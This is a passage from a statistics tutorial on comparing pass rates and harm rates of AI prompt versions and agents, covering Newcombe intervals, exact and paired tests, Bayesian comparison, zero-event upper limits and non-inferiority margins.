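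Goldstein and Healy (1995) proposed bars of this length for charts that compare many averages. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003) studied the overlap method with algebra and simulations in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, and Cumming lists them among several groups who arrived at roughly 84%. *Contrasting Diversity Values* reports a typical set of 10,000 simulated comparisons between samples from identical populations. The 95% intervals falsely separated in about 0.5% of comparisons and the 84% intervals in about 4.6%, which is close to the 5% that a conventional test allows.

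In the Wilson formula, z and n appear only as z²/n, so halving z² has the same effect as doubling n. For an 83.4% interval z² is 1.92, half the 3.84 of a 95% interval. The 83.4% intervals for 30 and 40 passes in 50 runs are therefore identical to the 95% intervals for 60 and 80 passes in 100. They are 50.2–69.1% and 71.1–86.7%, which do not overlap, in agreement with the test.

The same property makes the chart easy to misread. Anyone who takes the bars for ordinary 95% intervals will think the developer made twice as many runs as it did. Cumming objects to adjusted intervals because readers are used to 95% bars, and he doubts that many would keep an unfamiliar level in mind, even with a clear label.

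The 83% level is also correct only for intervals of equal width. If the new prompt has 50 runs and the old one 200, one standard error is about twice the other, and 83.4% intervals that don't overlap then correspond to a p-value of at most 0.063 instead of 0.05. With 50 new runs against a baseline of 5,000, that limit rises to 0.13, and the correct level would be about 93%. An evaluator can calculate a level for each pair, as Tryon (2001) proposed, but a chart of several versions may then need a different level for every pair.

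Paired data cause a worse problem. Developers often give both versions the same tasks, and hard tasks then tend to lower both rates together. If r is the correlation between the two observed rates, the variance of the gap is s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂. When both standard errors equal s and r = 0.5, the gap's standard error is s instead of 1.41s. A gap of 1.96s is then significant, but the 95% intervals don't separate until the gap reaches 3.92s, and even the 83.4% intervals don't separate until it reaches 2.77s. Neither chart shows the correlation, so readers can't work it out from the bars. For such data, Cumming advises calculating an interval for the paired differences.

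### Is separation a good rule for evaluations?

A developer could still act only when the 95% intervals separate. The rule needs only a published chart, and it produces few false alarms. If both versions had a true pass rate of 50%, their Wilson intervals at 50 runs would separate by chance in about 0.7% of comparisons, while the pooled z-test would report a significant difference in 5.7%. The neuroscience paper *Multisensory integration of stimulus-driven and goal-driven signals during urgent saccadic choices* used this rule, calling results "decidedly different" if their 95% intervals did not overlap. It described the rule as a shortcut and stated that touching intervals corresponded to p-values between 0.01 and 0.001.

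Requiring the intervals to separate is a strict test, which has some value when a developer compares many prompt versions. Five versions make ten pairs, and testing each pair at the 0.05 level could produce at least one false alarm far more than 5% of the time. At 0.006 per pair, that chance is at most about 6%. The strictness also helps when runs carry less information than their number suggests. If repeated attempts at the same tasks doubled the true variance of each rate, requiring separation would still be roughly a 5% test.

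The price is a large number of missed improvements. Suppose the true pass rates are 60% and 80%.

| Runs per version | Pooled z-test detects the difference | 95% Wilson intervals separate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 27% |
| 100 | 88% | 63% |

At 50 runs, a developer who waits for the intervals to separate will miss a real 20-point improvement almost three times out of four. Missing a difference is more serious for harm rates, because a developer who reads overlap as "no difference" may release the more harmful version. Testing at the 0.01 level is a more transparent way to reduce false alarms, and it also works for cells of unequal size.

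AI researchers have nonetheless adopted the overlap rule. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose ranking language models with Bayesian credible intervals and advise evaluators to "not declare a winner when intervals overlap". They hope this will stop leaderboards from changing with every tiny gap. But their own rankings use a much looser standard. They give two neighbouring models different ranks when the difference between their scores reaches 1.645 times the standard error of that difference. For intervals of equal width not to overlap, the difference would have to reach 2.77 times its standard error.

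The choice matters a lot when two models have similar success rates. In one of their simulations, two artificial models answered 30 questions with true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. Telling them apart took about 199 trials per question at the 1.645 threshold and 285 at 1.96. By the same scaling, their intervals would need about 570 trials per question to separate. An evaluator who followed the written advice would therefore need almost three times as many trials as one who copied the calculation.

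*VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) reports Wilson intervals for tests on a real robot arm. Each system made 42 attempts, three at each of 14 tasks. The baseline control model succeeded in 14.3% of its attempts, and three versions of a new agent that plans and monitors the robot's work succeeded in 40.5% to 45.2%. The intervals for the three agent versions overlap heavily, and Chen and colleagues write that ranking them would take a larger study. Even the largest gap among the three has a p-value of about 0.66, which supports their caution.

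One success in 42 attempts can determine whether an agent's interval overlaps the baseline's, while barely changing the evidence that the agent outperforms it. The baseline's interval is 6.7–27.8%. The full agent had 18 successes and an interval of 29.1–57.8%, which is separate from the baseline's. A reduced version had 17 successes and an interval of 27.0–55.5%, which overlaps the baseline's by 0.8 points. Treating the attempts as independent, the pooled z-test against the baseline gives a p-value of 0.004 for the full agent and 0.007 for the reduced version.

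## Which calculation should decide whether two rates differ?

To decide whether the new prompt is better, the developer should calculate one interval for the gap between the two pass rates instead of comparing two separate intervals. In 1998 Robert Newcombe published a method that calculates this interval from the Wilson limits. For the running example it gives a gap of 20 points with a 95% interval from about 2 to 36 points. That interval excludes zero, although the two Wilson intervals overlap. Other standard methods give the same conclusion for this example, but the conclusion depends on the method when results are slightly weaker, so the developer needs to choose a method before seeing the data.

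### Newcombe's interval for the gap

Write d for the observed gap, p̂ for each observed rate, and L and U for the lower and upper Wilson limits. Newcombe's limits are then

lower limit = d − √((p̂_B − L_B)² + (U_A − p̂_A)²),

upper limit = d + √((U_B − p̂_B)² + (p̂_A − L_A)²).

The true gap could be smaller than the observed 20 points if B's true rate is lower than observed or A's is higher. The lower limit therefore uses the distance from B's rate down to its lower Wilson limit (13.0 points) and the distance from A's rate up to its upper limit (12.4 points). The square root of the sum of their squares is 18.0, and subtracting this from the observed gap gives a lower limit of 2.0 points. The upper limit uses the distance from B's rate up to its upper limit (8.8 points) and from A's rate down to its lower limit (13.8 points). These combine in the same way to 16.4, and adding this to the observed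 gap gives an upper limit of 36.4 points.

Squaring the distances before adding them treats the errors in the two cells as independent, since the variances of independent errors add. Requiring that the Wilson intervals not overlap is equivalent to adding the distances directly, which gives 25.4 points instead of 18.0.

The size of the improvement is also very uncertain after 50 runs. If switching prompts is worthwhile only for a gain of at least five points, the developer still doesn't know whether to switch. With 60 and 80 passes in 100 runs per prompt, the interval would be 7.3 to 31.9 points, which is entirely above five.

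Newcombe compared eleven methods, including his own. According to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, his method had better coverage than any of the simple ones, but the comparison mainly covered groups of 5 to 50 and included no exact method. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015) found the coverage and precision of Newcombe's method comparable to those of the Miettinen-Nurminen interval, another well-regarded method.

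The textbook Wald interval for the gap looks similar here, at 2.5 to 37.5 points, but Mohammed (2026) calculated its exact coverage in *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* and found it below the stated level almost everywhere. *Optimal confidence interval for the difference of proportions* (2023) describes a correction by Agresti and Caffo. It adds one pass and one failure to each version's counts before applying the Wald formula, which gives 1.9 to 36.6 points.

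Mohammed objects that Newcombe's method combines two one-version intervals without testing the gap itself. His alternative includes every gap that is compatible with the data for some pair of true rates. It assumes the largest standard error each gap allows, which occurs when the two rates lie evenly around 50%. The interval for the running example becomes 0.4 to 38.1 points, and it would be the same for 20 and 30 passes because the formula uses the gap but not the individual rates. This assumption widens the interval only slightly when the rates are near 50%, but Mohammed acknowledges that the interval is too wide when both rates are close to 0% or both are close to 100%. Newcombe's interval adapts to the observed rates, so it is the better default for pass rates like these.

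The Python library statsmodels computes Newcombe's interval with `confint_proportions_2indep(40, 50, 30, 50, method="newcomb")`, although Bowyer and colleagues write that standard software libraries lack the method. Some AI evaluators already use it. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* gives Wilson intervals for each model's accuracy and Newcombe intervals for differences between sets of questions. It also warns against using overlap between Wilson intervals to compare models.

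### Four tests of the same counts

A developer who needs a yes-or-no answer can run a significance test. The table applies the main methods to the running example and to a pair of rates near 50% with the same gap.

| Method | 30 and 40 passes of 50 | 20 and 30 passes of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcombe interval | 2.0 to 36.4 points | 0.5 to 37.5 points |
| Pooled z-test | p = 0.029 | p = 0.046 |
| Barnard's test | p = 0.035 | p = 0.057 |
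| Boschloo's test | p = 0.035 | p = 0.057 |
| Fisher's exact test | p = 0.049 | p = 0.071 |
| Bayesian probability that B is better | 98.5% | 97.6% |

The pooled z-test, used in section 3, is the easiest to do by hand. The shared pass rate is 70% (70 passes in 100 runs), so the standard error of the gap is √(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/50 + 1/50)), or 9.2 points. The observed gap is 2.18 standard errors, which gives the p-value of 0.029.

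This calculation assumes the gap between the two rates follows a bell curve, although pass counts are whole numbers. At 50 runs, this causes a small error that raises the test's false-alarm rate, which was 5.7% instead of 5% in section 3.

Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by taking the total number of passes as fixed. Suppose the prompts made no difference, and 70 of the 100 runs would have passed with either prompt. If the labels "A" and "B" were assigned to the runs at random, 50 of each, version B would receive 40 or more of the 70 passes in 2.4% of random assignments. Version A would do so equally often, so the two-sided p-value is 0.049.

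Fixing the total makes the test conservative, meaning that it raises fewer false alarms than the stated 5%. If the total is 50 passes, the two versions can split them 30 to 20 or 31 to 19, with nothing in between. These splits have p-values of 0.071 and 0.027. Only the second is significant at the 0.05 level, so the false-alarm rate for that total is 2.7%. Across all possible totals, when both true rates are 50%, Fisher's test at n = 50 raises a false alarm in only 3.5% of comparisons, which gives it less power than a test that used the full 5%.

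The developer fixed the number of runs at 50 per version, but not the number of passes. George Barnard's test follows that design more closely. It assumes that both versions have the same true pass rate and adds up the binomial probabilities of every pair of counts at least as extreme as the observed pair, usually using the z-test's statistic to measure how extreme a pair is. Because the shared rate is unknown, the test repeats this sum for every rate from 0% to 100% and takes the highest total as the p-value. In the running example, the p-value is 0.035, which occurs at a shared rate of 50%.

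Boschloo's test works the same way but ranks the pairs of counts by their Fisher p-values. Its p-value is never larger than Fisher's, so it detects every difference that Fisher's test detects and sometimes more. It still keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. SciPy provides Barnard's test as `barnard_exact` and Boschloo's as `boschloo_exact`.

Fisher's test is still defensible because the total number of passes gives a lot of information about how hard the tasks are but almost none about which prompt is better, so fixing it removes an unknown that doesn't matter. Statisticians who accept that argument but dislike the lost power can use the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives p-values of 0.032 for the running example and 0.049 for the other comparison. Its false-alarm rate can slightly exceed 5%, but according to *Frequentist Evaluation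 of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009), Agresti and Min recommend mid-p tests to users who don't need strict coverage.

In the second comparison, the z-test and the mid-p test find a significant difference, while Barnard's, Boschloo's and Fisher's tests do not. The evidence hardly changes from one method to another, and one more pass for version B would bring every p-value below 0.05. The disagreement matters only because the developer has to act on a threshold. It also lets people abuse the choice of test by reporting a p-value of 0.046 if they want the new prompt to win, or 0.071 if they don't.

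### The Bayesian comparison

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation for small evaluations. With a uniform prior for each version, the possible true rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 31 and 21 for A, and 41 and 11 for B. The developer draws a few thousand random values from each distribution, pairs them, and subtracts A's value from B's. B's value is higher in about 98.5% of pairs, and the middle 95% of the differences run from about 2 to 36 points, almost the same as Newcombe's interval.

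A product team deciding between two prompts usually wants a probability like that 98.5%, which no p-value provides.

Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham showing that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with a very pessimistic prior. In effect, the prior gives version A one imaginary pass and version B one imaginary failure. The probability that A is the better version is 1.5% with uniform priors and 2.4% with Altham's, which is exactly the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test.

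Bowyer and colleagues also ran the simulations described in section 1 on pairs of models. The textbook interval for the difference fell far short of its stated coverage when there were few questions. They then examined the odds ratio, which divides one model's ratio of passes to failures by the other's. Intervals from Fisher's test covered the true odds ratio too often, and some were useless because they were infinitely wide. This happened to 43.5% of them with three questions and 1.9% with 100. The Bayesian intervals had close to the stated coverage for both the difference and the odds ratio at every sample size.

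A frequentist could object that the Bayesian method was compared with weak alternatives. Bowyer and colleagues mention Newcombe's interval as a better frequentist method but did not test it. As in the simulations of single rates, the Bayesian method also had an advantage because its prior matched the distribution that produced the true rates. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the comparison with other distributions and with fixed pairs of rates, such as 80% and 72%, and report that Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below the textbook method's. These results reduce the concern about the prior, but they don't show that the Bayesian method is better than Newcombe's.

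The prior is a more serious problem when comparing two prompts. Independent uniform priors imply only a 19% chance that the two true rates lie within ten points of each other. Most developers who rewrite a prompt for the same agent would expect a much smaller change than these priors imply. If the prior for the gap is instead a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten points, a rough calculation puts the probability that B is better at about 95% rather than 98.5%, and the best estimate of the gap at 11 points rather than 20. A Bayesian would answer that this dependence on the prior is a virtue, because the assumption is stated openly and anyone can change it.

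The choice of calculation has less effect on the decision. If the developer declares a winner whenever the uniform-prior probability exceeds 97.5%, two versions with true rates of 50% will produce a false winner in 5.7% of comparisons at n = 50, the same as with the pooled z-test. At these sample sizes, the uniform-prior method mainly states the result more usefully, and it doesn't extract more information from the runs.

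### When both versions face the same prompts

If the developer gives both versions the same 50 prompts, the two cells are no longer independent. The methods above ignore the correlation described in section 3, but comparing the versions prompt by prompt accounts for it.

McNemar's test ignores every prompt on which versions A and B had the same result. If neither version is better, each remaining prompt is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. Suppose B alone passed 12 prompts and A alone passed two. Fourteen coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2 about 1.3% of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.013.

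The same totals of 30 and 40 passes can arise in many other ways:

| Only B passed | Only A passed | Both passed | Both failed | Exact McNemar p-value | Newcombe's paired interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0.002 | 8.1 to 31.5 points |
| 12 | 2 | 28 | 8 | 0.013 | 5.6 to 33.5 points |
| 16 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 0.052 | 2.0 to 36.4 points |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.099 | −1.3 to 39.1 points |

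A ten-prompt advantage is more convincing when the two versions disagree on 10 prompts than when they disagree on 30, because chance is less likely to produce a gap that large from fewer disagreements. The number of disagreements can't be calculated from the two pass rates, so the developer has to save each version's result on every prompt.

The row with 16 and 6 shows what independent runs would produce on average. If A passes 60% of prompts and B independently passes 80%, B alone passes 0.8 × 0.4 × 50 = 16 prompts and A alone passes 0.2 × 0.6 × 50 = 6. Pairing then adds no precision, and the interval is the same as for independent cells. The exact McNemar p-value is just above 0.05, although the interval excludes zero. Like Fisher's test, McNemar's exact test fixes a total (here the 22 disagreements) and is conservative for the same reason.

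The paired intervals come from a companion paper, Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*. If the two Wilson distances for a limit are a and b, the paired method replaces √(a² + b²) with

√(a² + b² − 2rab),

where r is the correlation between the two versions' results across prompts. A small correction reduces r when it is positive. For the row with 12 and 2, r is 0.41 before the correction and 0.36 after it, which shortens the interval from 34 points to 28.

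Newcombe calculated the coverage of ten paired methods for 9,100 combinations of true rates, correlations and sample sizes, with 10 to 100 pairs. The corrected method averaged 96.7% and never fell below 90.3%. The textbook paired interval averaged only 85.4%. An interval that many people would call exact averaged 78.2%, because it treats the observed share of disagreements as the true share. McNemar's test doesn't have this fault, since it depends only on how the disagreements split.

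Pairing helps more when the two versions' scores are more strongly correlated. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on the questions of popular benchmarks, and calls paired analysis a "free" way to reduce variance. For two versions with similar pass rates, pairing at a correlation of 0.5 reduces variance as much as doubling the number of runs. Correlations may be weaker for agents that behave differently on every attempt, because the two versions don't share that random variation. Running each prompt several times creates a separate dependence problem, which section 7 covers.

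Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons, with correlations that were mostly positive. All the non-Bayesian intervals they tried had poor coverage when there were few questions, but they again did not test Newcombe's paired method. Their Bayesian method for paired data estimates the correlation along with the two pass rates. They consider the simpler unpaired Bayesian method a reasonable fallback, though its intervals are wider when the two versions tend to pass the same questions.

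### A real comparison at 100 runs

A robotics study from October 2026 illustrates these choices. *Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) tested whether a simulated robot performs better when the AI model controlling it can consult lessons and images from earlier attempts. In the second experiment, one arm of the robot had to reach a target position. The same model succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts without the stored lessons, then in 20 of 100 with them.

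Both sets of attempts used the same 100 starting configurations, so Tu planned to use McNemar's test. The analysis rules, fixed before the results, required the pooled z-test instead if the recorded starting positions did not match to within a tenth of a millimetre. On 17 attempts they did not match, because the software had recorded the first position after the robot had already moved one step. The random seeds matched in all 100 cases, so the pairing was almost certainly real, but Tu followed the rule and used the pooled z-test.

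The z-test gave a p-value of 0.259, and Newcombe's interval for the six-point gain ran from −4.5 to +16.4 points. Tu reported McNemar's test only as a check. Nine starting configurations led to success only with the lessons and three only without them, which gives an exact p-value of 0.146. Newcombe's paired method gives an interval of about −1.1 to +13.4 points from these counts, nearly a third narrower than the unpaired interval. The difference is not significant in either analysis, but both intervals include gains of more than ten points, so Tu does not claim that the lessons have no effect on this task.

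The choice of test could have mattered more in the first experiment, where two trained versions of the model succeeded in 26 and 15 of 100 attempts. The z-test gave a p-value of 0.054 and McNemar's test gave 0.046, on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 threshold. Tu had registered a stricter threshold of 0.020 for this comparison, so the difference was not significant by either test. With a threshold of 0.05 and no rule for choosing the test, Tu could have picked whichever test gave the preferred conclusion.

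### Choosing before the first run

The developer should start with the design, because it determines which methods are valid. If both versions will face the same prompts, the developer should choose the exact McNemar test in advance and use Newcombe's paired interval to estimate the size of the difference. If each version will have its own independent runs, Boschloo's test and Newcombe's ordinary interval are the better choice. Boschloo's test keeps the false-alarm rate within 5%, as Fisher's does, but has more power. The pooled z-test is a reasonable substitute when a false-alarm rate of 5.7% instead of 5% would make no practical difference.

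A team that would rather act on the probability that the new version is better can use the Bayesian comparison instead. The team should write down the prior and the probability that would trigger a switch, and show how the answer changes under a prior that expects small differences.

Only the method the developer named decides the result, even if another method gives the opposite answer. With 20 and 30 passes, Boschloo's test gives a p-value of 0.057, while Newcombe's interval starts at 0.5 points and so excludes zero. A developer who had named Boschloo's test would report that the difference was not significant at the 0.05 level, and would print the interval beside it so that readers can see how close the result was. The plan also needs a fallback for technical failures, such as lost records of which run belonged to which prompt. Running both the paired and the unpaired test and keeping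 the smaller p-value would make a false alarm more likely.

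## What can zero or a few harmful outcomes show?

Version B caused harm in five of its 50 runs and version A in none. The Wilson intervals for their harm rates, 0–7.1% for A and 4.3–21.4% for B, overlap. Newcombe's interval for the difference is 0.9 to 21.4 percentage points, which barely excludes zero, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.056. An increase in the harm rate from zero to 10% would alarm most developers, but 50 runs per version hardly establish that the rate rose at all. Harm rates are harder to compare than pass rates because the evidence comes almost entirely from the harmful runs, which are few.

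### Counting harmful outcomes instead of runs

If the two prompt versions were equally harmful, each harmful run would be equally likely to come from either one, because both had the same number of runs. The probability that five harmful runs all come from the same version is then about the probability that five coin tosses all land the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. For six, it is 3.1%. Fisher's test gives slightly lower figures because the number of runs is limited. With 50 runs per version, its p-values are 0.056 for five harmful outcomes against none and 0.027 for six against none. With 100 runs per version, they are 0.059 and 0.029.

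Version B needs six harmful outcomes to show a difference, whether there are 50 or 100 runs. The table gives the smallest counts in B that show a difference, which are almost the same for both sizes.

| Harmful outcomes in A | Needed in B for Fisher's p < 0.05 | Needed in B for separate 95% Wilson intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 (13 with 100 runs) |

Boschloo's test, the default from section 4 for independent runs, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for five harmful outcomes against none, so a developer who had chosen this test in advance would call the difference significant.

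Extra runs help mainly by giving harm more chances to occur. A prompt that causes harm in 5% of runs produces six or more harmful outcomes in only about 4% of 50-run cells, but in 38% of 100-run cells. McGrath and Burke point out that even in 100 runs, an event with a true rate of one in 1,000 has a more than 90% chance of not occurring. They recommend judging precision relative to the rate. A margin of error of five percentage points may be acceptable for a rate of 10%, but it is useless for a rate of 0.1%.

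### The upper limit after a clean series

When no run causes harm, the lower limit is zero, so only the upper limit is informative. Setting the observed rate to zero in the score-test equation from section 2 leaves

p² = z²p(1 − p)/n.

Dividing by p and rearranging gives the upper limit, z²/(n + z²), which is 7.1% for 50 runs and 3.7% for 100. The Wilson formula also works when every run fails. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested whether language models correctly open and close blocks of code in formatted text. Under some conditions, all 180 of a model's responses were faulty, and the Wilson interval for that failure rate was 97.9–100%.

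Many people know a simpler formula, the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in 1983 in a medical article called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" If a system has a true harm rate of p, the chance of n harm-free runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still gives a clean series at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which makes this close to 3/n. The rule gives 6% for 50 runs and 3% for 100, and the exact values are 5.8% and 2.95%.

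The rule of three gives lower limits than Wilson's because it allows a larger chance of error. A two-sided 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of missing on each side. When no harmful outcomes occur, the lower limit is zero and the true rate cannot fall below it, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains. The rule of three puts the full 5% on the upper side. Either convention is defensible, but an evaluator should state which one produced the limit, since the same 50 runs can be reported as "at most 7.1%" or "at most 6%".

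An evaluator who wants a one-sided 95% upper limit should use the exact formula rather than Wilson's with z = 1.645. For 50 runs with no harmful outcomes, Wilson's formula gives a limit of 5.1%, but a system with that harm rate has a 7% chance of producing no harmful outcomes in 50 runs, rather than the intended 5%.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The researchers called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare keyhole surgery the method of choice based on one such series.

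Reversing the formulas shows how many harm-free runs a developer needs to bring the upper limit below a chosen rate:

| To bound the harm rate below | Two-sided 95% Wilson | One-sided 95% exact |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 runs | 29 runs |
| 5% | 73 runs | 59 runs |
| 2% | 189 runs | 149 runs |
| 1% | 381 runs | 299 runs |
| 0.1% | 3,838 runs | 2,995 runs |

Every run has to be free of harm. If the plan allows one harmful outcome, the exact requirement for a 1% bound rises from 299 runs to 473. A system with a harm rate below 1% can also fail the test. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of 299 clean runs is only 22%, and at 0.1% it is still only 74%. Lu describes this balance between accepting an inferior product and rejecting a good one as the essential problem of performance testing.

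### Upper limits are not estimates

After 50 clean runs, the upper limit for the harm rate is 7.1%, but much lower rates fit the data better. The limit therefore doesn't mean that the harm rate is probably near 7.1%, and developers run into problems when they use it as an estimate in further calculations.

Suppose version A has no harmful outcomes in 50 runs and version B has none in 100. The rule of three gives upper limits of 6% and 3% on their harm rates. B's limit is lower only because B was tested more, and nothing in the data suggests that it is safer. Adding the limits for different kinds of harm is also misleading. If a developer checks for five kinds of harm and finds none in 50 runs, the five limits add up to 30%, but the limit for "at least one kind of harm" is still 6% because no run had any of the five. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes combining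 rule-of-three limits in general because doing so compounds their pessimism.

*The First Positive* gives an extreme medical example. A test for a very rare condition had produced no false positives in 13,000 uses. The probability that its first positive result was genuine was 1.7% using the upper limit for the false-positive rate, 3 in 13,000, and 100% using the lower limit of zero. Even a very narrow interval for one rate can therefore leave a decision unresolved.

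Bayesians would use information from outside the test. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on a scan, that had caused no reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, but the known reaction rate for the older agent was about 0.15%. At that rate, 167 patients would produce no reactions 78% of the time, so the result provided little evidence about the new agent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and to put such knowledge into the prior, because deliberately cautious limits can lead to poor decisions later.

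The prior may determine nearly all of the result. For example, a prior with an average harm rate of 0.2%, worth about 500 earlier runs, puts 95% of the probability below 0.60% before the new prompt is tested and below 0.54% after 50 runs with no harmful outcomes. Those figures are reasonable only if the new prompt resembles the old ones, which is what the developer is trying to find out. For a substantially rewritten prompt, the limit from the new runs alone is a better basis for the decision, with earlier experience reported beside it.

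### "No significant increase in harm"

If neither version causes harm in 50 runs, Newcombe's interval for the difference in harm rates extends from −7.1 to +7.1 points, even though every test gives a p-value of 1 and the developer can truthfully report no significant increase. If the old prompt never causes harm, the new one could still cause it in one run out of 14 without contradicting the data. With no harm in 100 runs of each version, an increase of up to 3.7 points remains possible.

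The phrase "no significant increase" can describe very different results. By Fisher's test, it applies even to five harmful outcomes against none. If a release note gave only that phrase, readers could not tell a version with no observed harm from one with an observed harm rate of 10%.

Perneger (2023) suggests reporting a likelihood ratio with non-significant results from clinical trials. This ratio compares how probable the data are under two stated hypotheses. A prompt that never causes harm is certain to produce 50 clean runs, meaning runs without harm, while a prompt with a 10% harm rate does so only 0.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 194 in favor of the harmless prompt, which is strong evidence against harm that frequent. When the alternative is a 2% harm rate, 50 clean runs give a ratio of only 2.7, which is weak evidence, and 100 clean runs raise it to 7.5.

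To claim that a new version is acceptably safe, a developer needs a non-inferiority test, which clinical researchers use to show that a new treatment isn't worse than the existing one by more than a stated amount. Before the runs, the developer sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in the harm rate. The new version passes only if the upper limit of the confidence interval for the increase is below the margin. Having too few runs widens the interval and makes the new version less likely to pass, whereas in an ordinary significance test it makes a real increase easier to miss, making the new version more likely to pass.

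Suppose the new prompt passes only if the upper limit for the increase in harm rate is below a margin of five points. With 50 runs per version, it cannot pass against a baseline with no harmful outcomes, because the upper limit is 7.1 points even if the new prompt has none either. With 100 runs per version, the upper limit is 3.7 points if neither version has a harmful outcome, so the new prompt passes. If the new prompt has one harmful outcome and the baseline has none, the upper limit is 5.4 points and the new prompt fails. When neither version has a harmful outcome, the upper limit for the increase equals the Wilson upper limit for one version's harm rate, so passing with a margin of one point takes 381 runs of each version.

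The margin has to be based on how serious the harm is, not on what a developer can show with 100 runs. A five-point margin would allow five more customers in every 100 to have their card details sent to a stranger, which is unacceptable at any sample size. The margin also has to take the old version's harm rate into account. If that rate is 0.1%, a two-point margin would allow a new version with a rate of 2.1%, which is 21 times as high.

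Easy tests weaken the argument further. If no task gives the agent a chance to leak card details, both versions will have clean records and the new one will look non-inferior even if it is more likely to leak them when it can. A grader that misses harm has the same effect. Developers can check for this by including a version they know to be harmful. If that version also produces 50 clean runs, the test cannot detect the harm.

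### Differences that matter

A large study can have the opposite problem, where a statistically significant increase in harm is too small to affect the decision. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. Another scaffold adds a second copy of the model as a critic. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately, and combines the answers. The study analysed 60,112 responses.

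Gringras reports the results partly as a number needed to harm, which is the average number of uses that produce one additional harmful outcome. It equals 1 divided by the difference between two harm rates.

| Scaffold | Safe responses (75.9% without a scaffold) | Change, with 95% interval | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points (−1.2 to −0.2) | 133 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points (−1.5 to −0.2) | 119 |
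| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points (−8.1 to −6.4) | 14 |

All three decreases are statistically significant. Before collecting the data, Gringras had set a margin of two points either way as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision. An equivalence test checks both sides of such a margin, while a non-inferiority test checks only one. Gringras describes the aim as separating "no evidence of harm" from "evidence of no harm". The ReAct and critic scaffolds pass the equivalence test because the 90% intervals for their differences from direct use lie entirely within two points of zero. Both are significantly worse than direct use but equivalent to it for practical purposes.

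Whether one additional unsafe response in 133 is negligible depends on how often people use the system and what "unsafe" means. At 10,000 queries a day, it amounts to about 75 more a day. In this study, unsafe responses included repeating a common misconception, agreeing too readily with the user and refusing a harmless request, but the same number would be intolerable if each one exposed somebody's bank details.

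The results also varied widely around the averages, and only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the equivalence margin. The critic scaffold met the margin overall, but on a benchmark for social bias it reduced the safe rate by about 7.6 points, far outside the margin. Part of the map-reduce result may come from how the test measures safety, because that scaffold usually removes the multiple-choice options before the model works on the parts of a question. The figure of 14 is therefore specific to these benchmarks and scaffolds, and a developer can't assume it holds for another system.

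In the running example, the observed gap of 10 points gives a number needed to harm of 10, and inverting the ends of Newcombe's interval gives a range from about 5 to 111. Inverting the ends doesn't give a usable range when the interval includes zero. If neither version had any harmful outcomes, for example, the interval runs from −7.1 to +7.1 points. The number needed to harm then has no upper limit, and for negative gaps it becomes a number needed to prevent one harm. When the interval includes zero, the developer should report the difference in percentage points instead.

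### Should harm have its own error rate?

Using the 0.05 level for both pass rates and harm rates treats two very different mistakes alike. A developer who misses a better pass rate loses an improvement, but one who misses an increase in harm may injure users who had no part in the decision. Mayo (1985) argues that public debate about hazards should cover the statistical issues, which people often leave to experts while they argue about policy. A significance level is a good example because it looks technical but determines how many harmful versions go undetected.

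A developer could use a one-sided Fisher's test for harm and raise an alarm at a p-value of 0.10 or below. With 50 runs per prompt, four harmful outcomes against none would then be enough, instead of the six needed under the usual two-sided rule. If the old prompt never causes harm and the new one causes it in 10% of runs, the chance of an alarm is 75% with the one-sided test and 38% with the usual rule.

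This rule causes more false alarms. When both versions have a true harm rate of 5%, it raises the chance of wrongly flagging the new one from about 0.4% to 3%. False alarms delay useful changes, including changes that would have reduced harm, and a team that sees many of them may start to ignore the test. They become more likely when the team checks many kinds of harm in every release.

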